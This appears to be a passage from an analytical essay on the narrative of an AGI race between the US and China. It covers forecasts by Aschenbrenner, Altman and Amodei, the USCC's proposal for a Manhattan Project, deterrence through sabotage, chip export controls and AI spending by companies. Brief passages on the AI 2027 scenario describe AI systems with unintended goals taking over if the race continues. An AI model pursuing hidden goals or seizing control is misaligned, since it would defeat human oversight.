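In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development between late 2026 and 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture under defense contracts. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects frightening demonstrations, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons, to change the mood in Washington as abruptly as COVID-19 did in March 2020.

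He insists that this claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but he also gives conditional advice: "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better." He argues that startups cannot withstand Chinese espionage, that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon, and that a government project is the only sane option. The New Atlantis describes him as both expecting and calling for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Combining the forecast with the advice is persuasive because a reader who accepts that the project is coming has little reason to ask whether it should happen, and will argue instead about how to run it.

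Aschenbrenner bases the rest of his advice on safety. He considers controlling superintelligence an unsolved problem, so its developers might have to stop for six months during the intelligence explosion. A country could stop that long and keep its lead if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. He therefore recommends that the United States protect its laboratories from spies, build its computing clusters at home and keep what he calls a healthy lead.

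Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument, since the size of the lead limits how careful the leading team can be. But in the model each team's capability is fixed at the start. In reality, an effort to lengthen the lead may make the other side try harder, which could shorten the lead. The leader would also have to choose to use its lead for safety rather than to get further ahead.

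Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty "fanciful". He reasons that two governments worried enough about AGI to negotiate would also realize that a few months' lead could be permanent, so each would be tempted to break the agreement in secret. He treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism" in *V. Parting Thoughts*. Its three tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "We need to not screw it up." In the same chapter, he rejects a pause and describes the series as the single most likely scenario, with very large error bars. This is a much more modest claim than calling a government project inevitable.

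### Altman's choice and Amodei's entente

Altman made a shorter version of the case in *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in The Washington Post on July 25, 2024. He describes two futures, one in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and another in which authoritarian governments use AI to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists his four proposals: stronger security, more physical infrastructure, trade diplomacy for AI and new ways of setting global norms. The day before the essay appeared, Altman complained to Axios that he was not seeing the seriousness the situation called for (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

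In 2015, Altman wanted "someone other than Google" to build AI first. In his 2024 article, he applied the same reasoning to countries, and OpenAI was now on the side he wanted to win. OpenAI also needed the infrastructure he asked for.

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine, economic development and other fields. Its section on peace and governance describes a plan he calls an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which he calls the stick, while offering a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to a growing circle of countries that supported it. The adversaries would eventually be isolated and better off accepting the same bargain.

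The three men differ in what they treat as inevitable and in what they would offer China.

| Author | Taken as given | Still open | Offer to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A government AGI project | When it starts and how competent it is | Noninterference and shared benefits, once the United States is clearly winning |
| Altman | A contest between democratic and authoritarian AI | Which side prevails | Continuing dialogue about norms, with no specific bargain |
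| Amodei | The arrival of powerful AI | Whether democracies prevail, which he calls "perhaps not even likely" | All the benefits, if it gives up competing |

Of the three, Amodei makes the weakest claim about inevitability, and he calls the entente his "current guess". His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is closer to Aschenbrenner's tone and describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable".

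Aschenbrenner and Amodei would both have the democracies get ahead before making China an offer. Until then, China would have no reason to hold back, and afterward it would have to trust a country that no longer needed its cooperation. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first during this period, because a country about to fall permanently behind might attack its rival's computing clusters while it still could.

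Both men also cite Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology, as a model. That program and the nonproliferation treaty that followed persuaded many countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Neither persuaded the Soviet Union, America's main rival, to give up the weapons it already had. The precedent is therefore much more encouraging for an offer to Brazil or Indonesia than for one to China.

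### AI 2027, a warning about the same race

In April 2025 a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed fictional scenario. The nonprofit's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written internal reports at OpenAI on how a race to AGI might unfold. He left the company in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

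Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* tells a technical story close to Aschenbrenner's but faster. AI agents automate research engineering by January 2027, and by September all AI research is automated and runs at 50 times today's pace. An arms race with China follows. Signs then appear that the AI systems may not have the goals their developers intended, and the story splits into two endings. The AI takes over if the Americans keep racing, and people stay in control if they slow down. Aschenbrenner wanted to win the race by a wide margin, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted readers to see how the race itself could lead to disaster.

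The authors told Lawfare that with unlimited time they would have portrayed a range of outcomes. They also said on the scenario's website that they did not recommend either ending as a plan. Such a disclaimer does little to reduce the risk of encouraging a race, because a reader may accept the scenario's picture of China and ignore its moral. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that the techno-thriller material about a threatening China drowned out the safety warning.

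The group's next essay addressed the problem more directly. In July 2026, it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios reported in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Under the plan, which Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China would open their AI research to each other so that neither has to race based on a guess about what the other is doing. The essay still forecasts superintelligence, but it offers both governments an alternative to racing.

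### The charge that the essays feed the race

Grace Werner, writing in Palladium a month after Altman's article, pointed out that Chinese leaders also hear what American executives tell Washington. If those leaders believed that the loser of the race would face permanent subjugation, they could logically either hurry to catch up or try to stop everyone, for instance by disrupting the production of advanced chips, much of which takes place in Taiwan. Americans would then cite China's reaction as a reason to go faster.

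As evidence, Werner listed Chinese limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund that China announced in May 2024. She presented both as retaliation for US trade policy, including export controls. They show that China responds to American actions, but they cannot show that it responds to American essays, because both came before any of the three essays was published.

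Werner concedes that AI is too powerful for the United States to let a rival have the advantage, and she says alarm would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed while Washington lagged. In 2024 she judged China to be about a year behind. She also thinks that competition with China is almost the only argument that wins both American parties' support for government spending. She thinks this explains why executives keep using it, but she objects that it works by making the world more dangerous.

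Werner calls this process securitization, a term from international relations for persuading an audience to see an issue as a threat to survival, which then justifies measures that people would otherwise refuse. Critics of AGI realism use the idea to dispute Aschenbrenner's claim of inevitability. If advocates and officials help decide what counts as a security threat, they could apply that label to particular dangers, such as AI that helps make biological weapons, without treating all AI progress as a contest with China. This argument has limits, because defense ministries would care about a technology that could locate nuclear submarines however anyone described it.

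The same critics doubt that a lead would bring stability. Other countries often respond to a dominant power by arming or allying against it, and a laggard could catch up unless there is a sharp gap between very capable AI and superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* likewise considers it unlikely that either country will lead by enough to spread its values unchallenged for long. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a forum post, asks which hard step in building AGI the US government could prevent China from reproducing. Enriching uranium was such a step in the 1940s, but AI may not have one apart from making advanced chips and paying for huge clusters.

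The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied to Amodei in October 2024 with *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He writes that if the West pursues the entente, this "virtually guarantees that China will too", and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He calls the result a suicide race. Like Katja Grace, he doubts that people can win it, because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

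Tegmark's two claims are in tension. If Chinese leaders also believed that AGI would destroy whoever built it, an American sprint would give them no reason to join in. His prediction about China therefore holds only if Beijing misjudges the danger or fears American domination even more. One reader who replied to his post saw a similar disagreement behind the whole debate, about whether people are more afraid of losing control of AI or of permanent authoritarian rule.

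Tegmark wants each country to ban AI that its makers cannot show to be controllable, while allowing "tool AI" that meets safety standards. He wants numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001 percent per hour of use. Countries would adopt the standards out of self-interest, as they do for medicines, so the plan could start without a treaty. But governments would have to agree that AGI is too dangerous to build, because a government that thought it could control AGI would still want to build it first.

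### What the essayists can say in reply

If the essays affected Beijing at all, it was probably by spreading the idea that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate all the others. Chinese officials did not need the essays to learn that AI mattered. China had announced its aim of leading the world in AI seven years before Aschenbrenner wrote, and he expected the same visible advances to alert both the American and Chinese governments. But officials could recognize AI's importance without believing that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate. They might equally see AI as a technology for factories and hospitals, where coming second would do little harm.

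Another reply is that silence would leave democracies unprepared. Aschenbrenner thought the government would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and prepare officials, and he warned that on the current course China could steal the results of American research. Werner shares his concern about theft and calls the protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, the most important factor in keeping America's advantage. But a government can guard those files without announcing a race. The need for security is therefore a better reason to publish his chapter on security than his chapter on the free world.

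The third reply is that a warning can prompt coordination, and some evidence supports this. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, the article quoting Musk reduced support for military AI investment. The AI Futures Project moved from describing a race to proposing a way out of one. But what readers conclude from a warning depends on what they already fear, and the most powerful person known to have read "AI 2027" was afraid of China.

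### Who read the essays, and what that proves

Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in a 2025 interview that he had read "AI 2027". When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know. He worried that Americans might pause and "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*.

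Vance's reading of "AI 2027" is the best-documented case of a senior official reading any of these essays, and it is evidence against the hope that a scary story about a race will make people want to stop. The case does not show that the essay caused his view, because he had already argued in a speech in Paris in February 2025, two months before "AI 2027" appeared, that the future of AI would not be won by worrying about safety.

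The evidence that *Situational Awareness* influenced the government is weaker. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized the essay for a general audience within weeks. *Antidote to situational awareness*, an online post, asserts that the essay "deeply influenced the national security apparatus" and the Trump administration, and cites a repost by Ivanka Trump. The repost shows that the essay reached the president's family, but she held no government position, and the repost is not evidence that the essay affected any decision. In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, a congressional commission proposed an AGI project much like the one Aschenbrenner had predicted. The essay may have influenced the proposal, but the order of events does not establish that.

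Shared language is also poor evidence of influence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the AGI race, which sounds like Aschenbrenner, but Americans have used the phrase "Free World" since the early Cold War.

The essays' effect on debate among AI researchers and writers is easier to document. Tegmark called *Situational Awareness* influential even as he attacked its conclusions, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) sets out the case for racing largely in Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's words. Tegmark later complained that many people in AI safety had joined a camp that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". According to him, its members say that superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own company or country had better build it. OpenAI's founders had reasoned this way in 2015, before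 the essays appeared, but the essays may have made the argument respectable to a wider audience.

The laboratories also influenced the essays. Aschenbrenner says he drew on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip, and he thanks OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and several other AI researchers for formative discussions. By his account, companies were already planning $100 billion clusters and scrambling for power contracts when he wrote. He could not have caused those plans, but he could have made investors and other outsiders take them seriously.

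### The 2024 forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted the near-term technology well. In June 2024 he expected AI to match experts within one or two model generations on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. That September, OpenAI announced that its o1 model had outscored the experts the company recruited for the test. His prediction that chatbots would become agents has also come true. He also forecast that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027, and that deadline has not yet passed.

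In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review, Dubach finds the predictions Aschenbrenner put dates on more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to treat AI as a matter of national survival, but Dubach notes that it loosened its export controls and struck commercial deals instead. The leading laboratories have not merged and still compete with one another. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project runs to 2028, so it has not yet failed.

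This record bears on the charge that his essay was self-fulfilling. The forecasts that came true were mostly about technology that companies were already building. Those that depended on Washington believing him have so far mostly not come true, even though Washington adopted much of the language of a race. Officials who talk about beating China while allowing sales of better chips to it have not accepted the theory that a few months' lead could be decisive.

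People in the laboratories did not all come around to the government project, although *Situational Awareness* had predicted that the leading scientists and executives would. Axios described a range of positions in July 2026 in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips that help China develop powerful models. One day later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development if the technology began to advance beyond human control.

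## The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project and what Washington did with it

Five months after Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to start such a project. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. Its 12 members can only advise, but people in Washington pay attention to it. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* says the proposal made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once.

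### What the commission asked for

The commission sent Congress 32 recommendations on November 19, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. The first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defense procurement, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

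The recommendation did not include a cost estimate. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, later estimated that the project would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, according to The Washington Times (2025).

On the day of the report's release, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Most of the commission's evidence about China is in one chapter of the report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024). According to the chapter, Chinese commentators called AlphaGo's defeat of China's top Go player in May 2017 a "Sputnik moment", and the government published its plan to lead the world in AI two months later. China's state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had passed $150 billion, and government departments wanted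 to increase the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025.

Most of the chapter's comparisons favor the United States. It cites an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Three American companies held 67 percent of the world's cloud computing market, and three Chinese companies held about 8 percent. The commission judged that the United States led in AI models and that China was having "mixed success" overall. The chapter offers good evidence that China's government wants to lead in AI and stop depending on foreign chips, but not that it has decided to build AGI.

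The chapter drew on a February 2024 hearing, recorded in USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Nine witnesses testified, none of whom worked for a laboratory trying to build AGI. The panel on China's military use of AI and quantum technology had one witness from the think tank CNAS and two from RAND. The other six came from a law firm, a biotechnology commission, two technology companies and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which sent two. Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, said in his opening statement that "technology dominance should be our north star". He gave a reason to worry about China that would hold even if nobody ever built AGI. China has four times as many people as the United States, he argued, so matching American productivity could give it an economy four times as large.

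### Lovely's critique and the commission's defense

The journalist Garrison Lovely responded on the day the report was released with an article titled "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race". Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim about China.

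Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which makes little sense. It also defined AGI inconsistently, as systems "as good as or better than" people that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are very different goals, and the people running a project would need to know which one to pursue.

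These mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the draft carefully, but they don't show that the commission was wrong about China's intentions. Lovely's evidence about those intentions is also limited. It includes the 2017 plan's target of a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Lovely converts this to about $190 billion, less than one forecast for the American market that year, and says it looks like ordinary industrial ambition. But a target set in 2017 isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted after ChatGPT. The commission also received classified briefings and put some of what it learned in a secret annex, so the public report may not contain all its evidence.

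Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. Kuiken gave the commission's fullest public defense in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), without mentioning Lovely. He recalled telling his fellow commissioners to always expect to be surprised by how advanced China was, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them. His account makes it less likely that the proposal was based on secret evidence of a Chinese AGI program. Like General Groves in 1944, Kuiken was planning for the worst, and no discovery about China could easily prove him wrong.

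Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government did. His answer leaves out the possibility that a race makes a disaster more likely whoever wins.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman published their critique the next month. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing and ask what follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to bring a sudden leap in power, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

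If both assumptions are true and the United States starts a crash program, Chinese leaders would expect to lose their nuclear deterrent when it succeeded and would have a strong reason to stop it first. They might try cyberattacks or strikes on data centers and chip factories, hoping that a limited attack would not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three conditions under which the United States could avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but that contradicts the second assumption. The United States might keep the project secret, which would be very hard at that scale. Or China might believe it could win, but then the United States would be in a close race that it could lose.

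A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of a hurriedly built system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces. If it succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overrule their country's democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman call these dangers successive barriers. For example, a country with an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the three would have only a 51 percent chance of getting past them all.

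The case in which China thinks it can win matters most for self-fulfilling predictions, because China would then have a reason to race rather than attack. An American project would also be much better evidence of American intentions than an essay or a speech. In the stag hunt, it could move China from guessing that America was racing to being nearly certain of it.

The argument applies only to people who accept its assumptions. The commission asked for AGI, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy. The argument doesn't apply to officials who expect that kind of gradual advantage, though they also have less reason to want a crash program.

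Katzke and Futerman's solution is less convincing than their warning. They propose an agreement not to build superintelligence and think inspectors could enforce it, because such a project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. But in 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence are selling general-purpose models to the public. The same data centers can train new models and serve customers, so inspectors would have a harder time determining what chips were used for than counting them.

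### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives a similar warning for different reasons. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang had published his "America Must Win the AI War" advertisement less than two months earlier. They argue that a Manhattan Project for AGI is based on the false assumption that rivals would let it succeed. A project that lost control of its AI would endanger every country, and one that kept control would threaten its rivals' survival, so rivals would have good reason to sabotage it either way.

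Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data center. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they deny advocating attacks. To keep the standoff stable, they suggest that governments agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

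The worked example shows how the threat of sabotage could stop a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that races alone gets 5 and leaves its rival with 0. Suppose the rival can sabotage the project, leaving each side with 2. Holding back is then worth 4 − 2p, where p is the probability that the rival races, and racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does. Holding back is better whenever p is below 1, so even a forecast that the rival will very likely race would not start a race.

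Mutual deterrence works only if both sides believe that sabotage would succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) agree that it would slow both sides down, but doubt that it would last. AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage stops working. That would leave only the threat of a missile strike, which they consider dangerously unstable. Governments that expect sabotage also have a reason to hide and fortify their projects now, which would make each side harder to monitor and more frightening to the other.

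Countries would also struggle to decide when to act under MAIM. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM a country would have to respond to research, and no single training run clearly marks the start of a bid for dominance. American laboratories have openly said that they are trying to build superintelligence, yet no Chinese attempt to destroy one of their training runs has become public. Beijing may not believe the laboratories, or it may prefer to copy their work, since a country that can steal a rival's results has much less reason to sabotage them. The Washington Times reports that Gladstone AI, a company that investigated the leading American laboratories, concluded that Chinese spies had "almost certainly" penetrated all of them.

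### Race language without a crash program

By 2025 politicians of both parties were talking about AI as a race. Abiri quotes from a Senate hearing that May. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America "has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". In July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race".

The plan lists more than 90 measures, but none is a program to build AGI. As Transformer describes it, the government would remove regulations, speed up permits for data centers, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI itself, especially for the military. American companies would sell their technology as widely as possible abroad. The plan also supports research on controlling AI systems and testing the most powerful ones for national security risks. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries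 Stay Neutral?* warns against treating the plan as a settled strategy, because factions in Washington were still fighting over each decision.

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". In the order, he declared that America was in a race for global dominance in AI. He directed the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific AI models and automate experiments in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

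| | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acquire AGI first | Speed up scientific research with AI |
| Who does the work | AI, cloud and data center companies under contract | Energy Department laboratories, with companies as partners |
| Money | New multiyear funding, which Kuiken put at $10–30 billion | No new money in the order; the department announced over $320 million in December 2025 |
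| Priority over other buyers | "DX" rating for AI supplies | No such rating |

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is therefore mostly rhetorical. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part in the Genesis Mission, but they still build their most advanced models independently and compete with one another. Congress has not created the program the commission proposed, but in the defense bill it passed in December 2025, it told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

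The government may not have started a project partly because companies were already paying for the race. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Kuiken's highest figure for the whole project is less than a tenth of that. Companies did not need the government's money, but they did want its permits, power lines and contracts.

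### Selling chips to the rival

Rendall and colleagues pointed out that a government set on reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to sell its rival better chips. The Biden administration had restricted such sales through export controls in 2022. In February 2025 Randall Schriver, another member of the commission, told Axios that the timing of DeepSeek's success was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter controls.

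The Trump administration briefly tightened export controls on chips. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, about a week before the AI Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department issued rules for these sales in January 2026.

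The chip sales do fit a different kind of race, in which winning means selling the most technology and China is both a competitor and a customer. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025) also points to a commercial motive, because American technology executives were looking for growth abroad. The administration still kept Nvidia's newest chips off the Chinese market, so it had not given up on staying ahead.

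Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026. A Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would have to decide whether to give more weight to that slogan or to the sales.

### Who promoted the race, and what they stood to gain

In "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how technology companies and their funders promoted the idea of a race with China. Liu's article in Transformer presents much of the research. The companies asked for very different policies in the name of beating China.

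| Promoter | What it wanted | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | More military spending on AI | Defense contracts; it won up to $10 billion worth |
| OpenAI | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits | Cheaper training and new customers |
| Meta, through a group it funds | No patchwork of state AI laws | Fewer rules to follow |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
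| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | Sales in China |

In its comments on the planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. Meta has used the argument since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions about chips from the same race. The existence of a race doesn't determine which policy a government should choose, so companies can cite it in support of whatever they already want.

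The funders had less obvious interests. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for work at CSET and RAND and for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It had no product to sell, but it had given OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Eric Schmidt chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. He also backed the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that continued the commission's work.

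Some members of the USCC had similar connections. When Helberg said that China was racing, he was advising Palantir's chief executive, and he later joined Trump's State Department. Kuiken advises the Special Competitive Studies Project and sits on an Anthropic advisory council, according to the Hoover Institution. Anthropic created that council in August 2025, so his seat cannot explain the recommendation he made the year before.

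Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors take a side in this debate. He calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and Hashim edits Transformer, which argues for more cooperation with China. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder, so the authors were at least willing to criticize the people who pay for their work.

Their research documents interests and access better than influence. Palantir, for example, might have won its contracts by making useful software. The best evidence of influence concerns people who moved into government. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traced key work on the 2022 chip controls to a few people with overlapping careers at CSET and the White House science office. Such careers put people with a particular view of China in a position to write the rules, whereas advertisements and lobbying can show what a company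 wanted.

### The case that the competition is real

Kuiken dismisses warnings about starting an AI arms race. In May 2025 he said one was already under way, and that China's best work was probably "behind the curtain". DeepSeek's progress gave his view some support, since few Americans had expected a Chinese company to come so close to the leading models. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese laboratory Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI. In March 2026 the Chinese government promised in its new five-year plan to "explore development paths" for general AI.

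That phrase is easy to misread, as the commission's own staff explained in Luong's paper that same month. Chinese documents use a term that can be translated as AGI, but it refers to broadly capable AI for purposes such as raising factory productivity, and does not set human intelligence as the standard. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, was more direct in his April testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026): "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI."

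Luong, who had testified at the commission's 2024 hearing before joining its staff, still thinks the two countries are in a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades. Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, and developers had already made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Factories and robot makers can use such models cheaply, and the data they collect can improve the next models, which gives more businesses a reason to adopt them. Chip controls do little to interrupt this cycle, because running a model in a factory takes far less computing power than training the best one.

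If Luong is right, American officials are right to worry about China, but an AGI Manhattan Project would not solve the problem. The United States might build the most intelligent model and still lose ground in manufacturing and in the global AI market. Luong leaves open whether China chose its strategy freely or adopted it because it lacked chips. If a lack of chips was the reason, looser American chip controls could make a Chinese push for AGI more practical, whatever China's leaders intend now.

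### What would Washington have done anyway?

Some of what the government did in the name of the race forecast had other main causes. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, presenting the order as a threat to innovation and free speech. After R1's release, Sacks said the model showed that Trump had been right, and China became a further argument for the repeal.

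In July 2024, four months before the commission's report, the Energy Department had already proposed a predecessor to the Genesis Mission, a large program to build scientific AI with its laboratories' data and supercomputers. The department's scientists wanted this for their own research and would probably have sought money for it under any president. Talk of a race may have made the Genesis Mission easier to launch and given it a grander name.

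The forecast probably mattered more to the wider campaign against AI regulation. Companies would have opposed costly rules anyway, as most industries do, but the claim that China would win made caution sound unpatriotic even to legislators who had no interest in helping any particular company.

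## Company spending and investors' bets on the race

Kuiken thought an AGI Manhattan Project might cost up to $30 billion over several years. In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are spending about twice that every month, mostly on data centers and chips. Their executives explain this spending to investors every quarter, and we may be able to tell from those explanations whether the companies are responding to customers, one another or a forecast.

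### What the companies are spending

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes each company's capital expenditure for 2023 to 2025 from its annual reports. The guidance for 2026 is from the October earnings calls, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) covers. None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027, so the last column shows Wachter and Wachter's estimates from June.

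| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Total | 141 | 219 | 360 | 720–740 | 985 |

(Microsoft's figures through 2025 are for fiscal years ending in June, and the two sources treat leases differently, so its jump in 2026 looks steeper than it was.)

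In October Amazon told analysts to expect "meaningfully more" spending in 2027, and Alphabet told them to expect a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them.

The companies' combined spending was flat from 2022 to 2023 and rose by more than half in 2024. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in mid-2024, when the companies were already carrying out that year's plans, so neither his essay nor later ones can explain how the boom began. The success of ChatGPT is a much better explanation.

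The companies behind OpenAI's Stargate project, including the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle, appealed to the race more explicitly. They said the project would secure American leadership in AI, and that they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day Wang's advertisement appeared. Research & Development World describes the plan as largely debt-financed.

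In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including contracts with cloud companies. CNBC reported the following February that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Much of this money pays other companies for capacity that they build, so those suppliers record OpenAI's commitments as orders.

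### Why building too little looks worse

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, gave the standard defense of this spending on a July 23, 2024, earnings call, saying the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He said this was partly because Google could find other uses for spare capacity. On Meta's call eight days later, Mark Zuckerberg said he would "rather risk building capacity before it is needed" than build it too late.

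In a podcast interview in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. He argued that a company that planned for superintelligence in five years would be badly placed if it arrived in three. His case depends on a forecast about the technology as well as a fear of rivals.

To illustrate the argument, suppose a company loses 200 if it builds capacity that nobody needs, and 1,000 if it doesn't build and then falls behind. Let q be the probability that the capacity will be needed. Building has an expected loss of 200(1 − q), and waiting has an expected loss of 1,000q. Building is better when q is above 1/6, so a company can be right to build even if it thinks the capacity will probably sit idle.

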